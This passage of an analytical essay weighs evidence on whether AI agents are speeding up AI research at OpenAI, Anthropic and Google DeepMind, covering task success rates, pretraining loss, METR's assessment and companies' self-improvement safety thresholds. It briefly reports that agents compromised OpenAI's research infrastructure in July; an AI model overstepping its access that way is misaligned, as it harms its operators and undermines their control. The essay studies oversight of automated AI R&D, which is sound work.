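of researchers' time. The same work would then take 87.1% as long, so the speed-up would be

1 ÷ (1 − 0.129) = 1.15

If requests and checks took a tenth of the time each task used to take, the saving would fall to 9.9% and the speed-up to 1.11.

Perfect agents wouldn't raise the speed-up by much. If they did all the monitoring and serving code without taking any of researchers' time, the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43, because the other 70% of the work would take as long as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. OpenAI made the same point about its own research in September, when it wrote that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. With the imperfect agents in the example, the other work grows from 70% to 80% of researchers' time.

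For the same reason, improving agents at the jobs they do worst can increase the speed-up most. Raising the rate for serving code from 25% to 50% would increase the speed-up from 1.15 to 1.22, while raising the rate for monitoring from 79% to 100% would increase it only to 1.18.

The supply of chips is another limit. Suppose an experiment takes a day to write, three days to run and a day to analyze. Agents that halve the writing and analysis time shorten the cycle from five days to four, a speed-up of 1.25 times. The researcher can start other experiments during the three days of waiting, but only if chips are available to run them.

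The gain could also be larger than calculated above, because the speed-up of 1.15 is based on researchers spreading the time they save over all their work. If developing and testing ideas had previously taken 20% of their time, and they spent all the saved time on it, they would have about 65% more time for it. Whether this helps depends on how much a shortage of ideas was holding the research back.

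Agents can also do work that nobody did before. Perhaps no one used to watch small experiments at night, and unnoticed faults wasted 5% of the computing time. If agents recovered four fifths of that, researchers would get about 4% more useful computing from the same chips. The time-saving formula leaves out this gain because no person ever spent time on the monitoring.

### Code, experiments and capability scores

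Arithmetic can't show how much agents speed up research, so it helps to look at what the research produces. OpenAI included three measures of output in its November report: lines of code changed, research experiments, and the OpenAI ECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Lines of code are the weakest of the three measures. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were contributing code faster, but that it was uncertain how the amount of code relates to research progress. An agent that copies a 300-line function instead of reusing it adds 300 times as many lines as one that adds the missing line to clear an outdated cache, even though the second change might save a team several days.

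Experiments are closer to research, since researchers learn from their results. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, and they rose along with Codex use. But Grendel1209 reads the November charts as showing that experiments per researcher hardly grew after July while agent use soared. If that is right, agent use per experiment rose almost tenfold.

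That would be a poor result if the agents were only meant to produce more experiments. But researchers may have used them to design better experiments or analyze the results more thoroughly, and the number of experiments wouldn't reflect either improvement. If chips were the limit, that number couldn't rise much however good the agents were.

The average per person can also fall while the total grows. Suppose 100 people each run 20 experiments a month. Agents then help them run 24 each and allow 50 colleagues who had never run any to run five each. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,650, but the average per experimenter falls from 20 to about 17.7.

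A capabilities index measures the goal of the research, which is better models. Its main weakness for this purpose is that it combines every cause of improvement, including more chips, better data and new training methods. It also lags, because a model released in October 2026 contains ideas from many months earlier, when agents were less capable and researchers used them less.

The index has sped up before, when coding agents were not yet good enough to be responsible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread on LessWrong, points out that the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

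Even that explanation combines several causes. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, notes that over the same few months, companies scaled up the computing power used to run models, used reinforcement learning more heavily, and had models write out their reasoning. One of its four measures, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A faster rise in the OpenAI ECI in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that AI is speeding up research, unless other evidence ruled out these other causes.

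### More chips and the summer restrictions

One factor besides agents that changed OpenAI's output in 2026 was computing power, which OpenAI says has grown significantly since 2025. A researcher with twice as many chips can run more experiments without any help from agents. Dividing the number of experiments by the computing power available would partly correct for this, although experiments vary greatly in size.

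The other was a series of restrictions on training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it uses for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. Until 6 August, most of the computing used for reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models, the company's most advanced, went to testing safety and security improvements.

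On 7 August OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of the GPUs in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth.

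This shift alone could have raised the number of experiments. Suppose an experiment on an Astra-class model needs 100 GPUs and one on any other model needs ten. Moving the GPUs as OpenAI did would then increase the number of experiments by about 15%, even though the total number of GPUs fell slightly. The shift happened in August, which was also the record month for experiments per experimenter.

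The restrictions could also have held the number down. Teams that spent late July rebuilding their workflows had less time for experiments, and may have used agents heavily to do it. That alone would produce some of the pattern Grendel1209 noticed.

Some effort also moved to safety and alignment research, which these output measures may not capture well. Making training safer, for example, may not raise the capabilities index. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, grew by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

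So much changed between July and October that the trend in experiments over those months is very weak evidence of whether agents help. Comparing teams would be more informative, because some used Astra heavily and others hardly at all, so the restrictions should have affected them differently.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different measure of progress four days after its November report. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledged that releasing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

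The calculation is simple, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. The model reads a text it did not train on and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90% would have a loss of 0.34, the same as if it had given each of them 71%. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

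Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the series for METR two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase and fitted two straight lines, leaving out the most recent point, an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

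The typical probability a model assigned to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it would in five years at the old rate.

This doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole became seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

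This measure therefore understates progress in the years before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's models became far more capable over those three years, mostly because of training after pretraining.

The ratio of seven is also sensitive to small errors in the older rate, because that rate is so small. If the loss had really fallen by 0.044 a year before the break, the ratio would be 3.5, even with the same 2026 results.

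A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have caused an error of this kind. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published series may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the file exactly as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 11% higher. This would hide some of the progress made before 2026. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve the problem, because the character count doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

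Other changes in training can distort the loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) mentions training a model to predict several tokens at once, and training data that worsens its perplexity in ways that are hard to undo. The paper's most extreme example is a model that never produces the letter "Z". Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing a "Z".

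The test data also has limits. OpenAI admits there isn't much of it, and it consists only of the company's own code. A pretraining mix with more code could lower the loss on this test without making the model better at predicting other text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

The acceleration is probably real, since the loss improved over several successive models, but its size is much less certain. A second test set of ordinary prose would show whether the acceleration extends beyond code.

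### What caused the fall

A company can lower pretraining loss by using more computing power, a better architecture (the design of the model's internal calculations), better training methods or better data. Agents can lower the loss only by helping with these, for example by finding a better mix of data or fixing a fault that was wasting chips. To measure the agents' contribution, OpenAI would have to work out which changes lowered the loss and how much agents helped make them.

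gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, offers an explanation that needs no AI assistance. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research at once and use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large run, since outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months.

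gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out of its analysis. An older model supports it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model from early 2025, before agents could have contributed much. OpenAI could evidently reach that level through size alone, so part of the improvement in 2026 may have been a return to larger models.

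The timing also makes it unlikely that agents started the acceleration. A model released in February 2026 was pretrained earlier, when researchers still made little use of agents, according to OpenAI's account of how its departments use Codex.

Agents may have contributed more to the later models, since OpenAI's researchers credited Codex with helping on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. But most of the growth in use came late. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values that use at API prices. If it doubled every month, researchers would have used only about an eighth as much in July as in October. Most of the agents' work in the fall of 2026 probably went into models that OpenAI had not yet released.

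Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of date on the horizontal axis, which could separate these explanations. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs would explain the whole improvement. If they fell below it, OpenAI would also have found ways to use compute more efficiently.

Researchers often describe the relationship between loss and compute with a formula such as

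loss = floor + A ÷ Cᵅ

Here C is the training compute, A and α are constants fitted to past runs, and the floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The compute needed to lower the loss by a given amount depends heavily on the floor. Suppose α is 0.05 and the loss starts 0.6 above the floor. To lower it by 0.117, the equivalent of nine months at the new rate, OpenAI would need 77 times as much compute. If the loss started 1.0 above the floor, OpenAI would need only 12 times as much. So if a run used ten times as much compute, better methods and data would have contributed a factor of nearly eight in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. These inputs are invented, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor as one difficulty with using perplexity.

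OpenAI could avoid relying on the formula by training small models in four combinations. The losses in this example are also invented.

| | Old amount of compute | New amount of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture, methods and data | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| New architecture, methods and data | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Extra compute alone lowers the loss by 0.06, and the new recipe alone lowers it by 0.05. Together they lower it by 0.12, slightly more than the sum, because the new recipe uses the extra compute better. Changing only the data or only the architecture would similarly show how much each contributes to the recipe's share. Small models take little enough compute to make such comparisons practical, although some improvements appear only at full scale.

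It is harder to tell how much of the recipe to credit to people and how much to agents. OpenAI could list the changes that lowered the loss most and record who proposed each one, who wrote the code and who noticed that it worked. But an agent that only wrote the code may have mattered more than these records would show. If a researcher had the idea in March and would not have had time to test it until September, the agent brought the improvement forward by up to six months.

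An experiment could capture both kinds of help. Few researchers would agree to give up their agents, as METR learned from its developers, but OpenAI could give a new agent to a randomly chosen half of its pretraining teams a month before the rest, and compare how much each group's changes lowered the loss with the same compute. This would measure only what the new agent added over the older one, and with few teams, OpenAI would need to repeat the experiment over several releases to tell a real difference from chance.

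## What evidence from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and outside assessors adds

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data. The companies use different measures, so a higher figure at one doesn't necessarily mean its AI contributes more.

### Anthropic's measure of AI-led work

Anthropic estimates what share of its research work is "AI-led", meaning that its model Claude takes the lead and people support it. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, so an eight-hour task counts eight times as much as a one-hour task. Claude made some of the ratings.

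Leading a task, in the ordinary sense of the word, is easier than doing it alone. An agent that plans an experiment, writes the code and analyzes the results has led the work even if a researcher corrected one setting, but OpenAI would count that correction as an intervention. However, OpenAI's rate covers only tasks researchers chose to delegate, whereas Anthropic's share also includes work people chose to do themselves.

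The two measures can therefore give very different results for the same team. Suppose a team has 450 hours of work. It delegates 50 tasks of three hours each and keeps the other 300 hours. Agents finish 23 of the tasks alone and lead another 16 with some correction, and people have to take over the remaining 11. The unaided success rate is

23 ÷ 50 = 46%

and the AI-led share is

(23 + 16) × 3 ÷ 450 = 26%

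These are the figures that OpenAI published for two-to-four-hour tasks in October and Anthropic for August, but here they describe one imaginary team.

If the team later delegates 100 such tasks with the same results, its unaided success rate stays at 46% while its AI-led share doubles to 52%. Some of the rise at Anthropic could also come from researchers handing over more work. Labelling work as either human-led or AI-led can also make gradual progress look sudden. If Claude's part in one kind of task grew from 40% to 60%, a rater might relabel all that work from human-led to AI-led.

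Using Claude as a rater also adds uncertainty. The record of a session may show every step the agent took but little of what the researcher worked out beforehand, so Claude could overestimate the AI's contribution. If the same bias affected both months, the 26% would be too high but the rise would still be real. If Anthropic switched to a newer version of Claude between February and August, the switch could account for some of the rise.

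*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line through the two published values reaches 50% in February 2027, but an S-shaped logistic curve reaches it in October 2026.

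### METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI, and published its findings on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

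Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Those dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. Outsiders rarely get this much access to a leading AI company, but METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models or get to do so, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

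Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
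|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it doesn't account for the choice of models. It also depends on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

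Estimates of the pace of progress depend on assumptions about task difficulty. Suppose Anthropic releases one model a year. The first solves only easy tasks, the second also solves medium ones, and the third also solves hard ones. Progress has been steady if the steps from easy to medium and from medium to hard are equally big, but the pace has doubled if the second step is twice as big as the first. The benchmark results are the same either way. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the results alone can't show which is right.

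METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, making the later improvement look too large, which would favor an estimate nearer 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In that case, including other companies' models could distort the comparison, which would favor 1.9.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, gives the new AECI trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the normal rate had been 18, the acceleration would be only 1.6 times.

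dprkay also redrew METR's chart several ways to see what else might fit. One version has a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and a slope 1.63 times as steep from then on. It matches the data quite well. A larger model can raise scores once without making later progress any faster, so this version leaves less acceleration to explain.

The unreleased models' scores kept rising after Mythos, which makes it harder to explain everything by a single jump. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. Some acceleration therefore seems likely, although the public evidence fits a true figure of 1.4 as well as it fits 1.9.

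### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, the extra progress is 0.9 times the earlier rate, and AI's part of that is

0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72

On this estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times, or to about 1.3 times if the calculation starts from the lower estimate of 1.4.

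*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident in ruling out one alternative explanation for the speed-up, faster growth in training compute. The interviews were more mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

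nostalgebraist proposes a cause that doesn't involve agents. Anthropic's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, as OpenAI's had in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

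METR accepts part of this, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It disagrees about why progress was still fast in October 2026. OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when its agents were too weak to explain it, so a lasting acceleration isn't by itself evidence that AI helped. METR presumably has stronger reasons for its 80% figure, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted them.

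Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have resolved the disagreement.

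Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR said readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

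METR's access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private reports differed. The public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

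Anthropic had reasons both to play up its progress and to play it down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company's product is improving quickly. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. METR's outside assessment is valuable partly because METR had no share sale or competitor to consider.

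### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind found much less acceleration in its own work. The safety and security report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a model released in October, states that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", meaning the whole process from an idea to a finished model. It also states that AI is automating some parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

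| Company | Published figure | Share of what? | What counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% in October | Delegated tasks of two to four hours | The agent finished without an intervention |
| Anthropic | 26% in August | Research work, weighted by human working time | AI led the work |
| Google DeepMind | About 12%, reported in October | Code changes | No person had to steer or contribute |

Ranking the companies by these percentages would be a mistake. If Google's figure gives every change the same weight, a one-line change counts as much as a 2,000-line change. The figure also leaves out research that produces no code.

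The 88% is also weak evidence about speed. If an engineer used to spend two hours on a change and now spends 12 minutes steering an agent, a person is still involved, but the engineer can make ten times as many changes in the same working time. Google's internal capability index is more direct evidence. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

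Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression in a *Financial Times* interview on 29 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He used the term in its weaker sense, in which AI helps researchers design architectures, adjust settings, generate training data and find bugs, and did not claim that the process runs without people.

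Timing might explain part of the difference. The October report accompanied Argon, while the interview came after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models, the last on 18 November. But releasing four models in five weeks is weak evidence about the pace of research, since a company can develop variants in parallel and stagger their launches.

Both accounts could also be true. If progress would have slowed by 20% because the easiest improvements had run out, and AI assistance made up the loss, AI would be a major factor in the latest gains even though the pace hadn't changed. The report seems the better guide to whether Google has sped up, because it compares progress over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for how much AI had helped.

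Google's agents don't seem to be far behind OpenAI's in everyday work. Naam estimated that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 12 minutes 80% of the time, and that Google's complete tasks of about nine minutes at the same rate. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam considers irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### Whether the companies' evidence conflicts

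Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's November report should lower confidence in METR's conclusions about Anthropic. GPT-6.2 is not far behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have had a large speed-up too, unless it follows an entirely different strategy. The number of experiments per researcher has leveled out, which doesn't suggest a large speed-up, although Grendel1209 notes that code per contributor has risen about eightfold.

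The argument is reasonable but has several weaknesses. It compares the models that the two companies sell, while METR's estimate relies partly on unreleased Anthropic models. OpenAI's researchers also lost time and computing power to the restrictions of July and August. Experiments per researcher are also a different measure from METR's, which tracks how capable the models are.

A rough calculation shows how much difference the argument should make. Suppose someone is 70% confident in METR's conclusion. They would expect a large speed-up at OpenAI with 60% probability if METR is right and 20% if it is wrong. They would expect a flat number of experiments with 40% probability if OpenAI has had that speed-up and 70% if it hasn't. The flat number is then 52% likely if METR is right and 64% likely if it is wrong, so their confidence should fall to

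0.70 × 0.52 ÷ (0.70 × 0.52 + 0.30 × 0.64) = 65%

The probabilities are invented, and someone who thinks the two companies are more alike should lower their confidence further. METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining losses, published a few days after Grendel1209's comment, is evidence in the other direction because it shows the loss falling much faster since early 2026. gw's point that OpenAI may just have fixed its earlier pretraining problems weakens that evidence.

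Mowshowitz and Cotra take METR's findings as evidence of a dramatic acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks they confirm what the companies' staff had been saying for some time. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, calls it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years, partly because doubling overall progress requires researchers to far more than double what they get done.

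The calculation starts from the two sources of progress, more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor, because the rate grows with the square root of labor. In general,

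overall rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(labor speed-up)

Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra gets four to nine times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, where on average they reported working about 12 times faster with the best internal model.

Because of the square root, small changes in the estimated acceleration make a large difference. The figures below use METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and leave out the adjustment for harder discoveries.

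| Overall rate compared with before | Labor speed-up that AI must provide |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 16 times |

All four rates come from METR's own analyses. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore follows from accepting that progress has about doubled, and isn't separate evidence of the doubling.

The same formula allows a rough comparison of the companies. The headcount answer in OpenAI's survey implied a labor speed-up of about 1.67 times, which gives an overall rate of 1.15. The Slack polls at Anthropic imply an overall rate of about 2.2, which suggests on its face that AI is helping Anthropic far more than OpenAI.

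But the two groups answered different questions. A researcher who now writes code 12 times faster might still refuse to lose half the team, because colleagues also suggest ideas, catch mistakes and decide what to work on. METR regarded the Slack polls as very loose evidence, partly because staff answered with emoji reactions. If OpenAI and Anthropic asked their own researchers each other's questions, much of the apparent difference between them might disappear.

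Public research records provide a check that doesn't depend on any company's staff. In August METR looked for signs of faster discovery in several fields (*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). Discoveries of software vulnerabilities and new mathematical results had clearly sped up. Records for training small models quickly, including those in the NanoGPT competition, had not, even though AI contributed to some of them. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model could improve on the best known solutions to every optimization problem they tried.

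This counts somewhat against the idea that AI had greatly sped up the search for better training methods by the summer. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, whose researchers have stronger models and far more computing power than most entrants in public competitions. The records also predate the autumn, when METR thinks AI contributed most.

Even people who accept METR's estimate disagree about what comes next. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this as well. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) accepts that AI has roughly doubled the pace, and concludes that a shortage of computing power for experiments cannot be as tight a limit as some economists have claimed. Davidson still thinks the shortage could become that tight later, as researchers' labor grows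 much faster than the supply of chips. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, which need more chips no matter how much labor is available.

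## How the figures bear on safety thresholds and proposals to pace development

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies call for extra precautions once AI can do enough of the companies' research. The success rates, surveys and capability scores described so far are evidence of how close that point is, but neither company defines its threshold as a success rate on tasks.

### The companies' thresholds

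OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.

The Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognize it by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace would have to last for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

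This wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the stronger safeguards it required for release. Reaching Critical for self-improvement might therefore lead to a short halt rather than a long one.

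Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as in effect from 8 July, sets one threshold for AI research, which the company's models can cross in two ways. One is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", in which progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. For the acceleration to count, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

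Anthropic illustrates what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years in one would give

9 × 9 = 81 times

If compute still only tripled, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which normally takes three years. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not double progress.

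### Whether success rates can show that a model has crossed them

OpenAI's High level is the closest to what its success rates measure, but the figures don't include a comparison with human assistants. Suppose a human assistant attempts two three-hour tasks a day and completes 90% of them without correction, or 1.8 tasks, while agents attempt ten and complete 46%, or 4.6. The agents would finish more than twice as many tasks despite succeeding about half as often, but whether the researcher is better off depends on how much trouble the other 5.4 cause. To use success rates as evidence for the High level, OpenAI could give the same tasks to mid-career engineers and count how often researchers had to correct their work.

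OpenAI's survey is more direct evidence, because the High level is about impact. A respondent who would give up four of ten colleagues to keep the agents values the agents as much as those four, or about two thirds of a colleague for each of the six who remain. The High level requires roughly one assistant per person. This suggests the agents were close to the threshold but below it, although the respondents may not have been comparing the agents with conditions in 2024.

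Even a perfect success rate on delegated tasks would not show that a model had reached the Critical level, because people would still be choosing the tasks. Low rates are more informative, because if agents need help with most of the serving code they write, OpenAI has not fully automated its research.

Success rates are also weak evidence about Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but this doesn't mean its models were improving twice as fast. The rates are more useful for judging what caused an acceleration, because automation could hardly be responsible if agents rarely finished their tasks.

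Success rates would have been a better fit for a level in an older version of Anthropic's policy. In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two and set the lower level at the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The current policy has no such level, but Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

Fixed tests can also saturate. Anthropic's best task-based tests had done so by the summer and could no longer help rule out a dangerous level of ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

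*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level would come too late, because seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring roughly three years of progress before OpenAI had to stop. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators in GPT-5.5's safety documentation. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests has reached two months.

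That limit would be clearer but not easy to measure, because two months is about 330 working hours and METR has few tasks anywhere near that long. If the best horizon was 48 hours in October and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach the limit around September 2027. Agents might still need a lot of help at work then, because they have done much better on METR's tests than on the tasks OpenAI's researchers give them.

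### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. METR reviewed the part of the August report on automated research and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a company's models can improve twice as fast for some time before any of them could cause a catastrophe. The threshold is useful as a warning only if it is crossed before that point.

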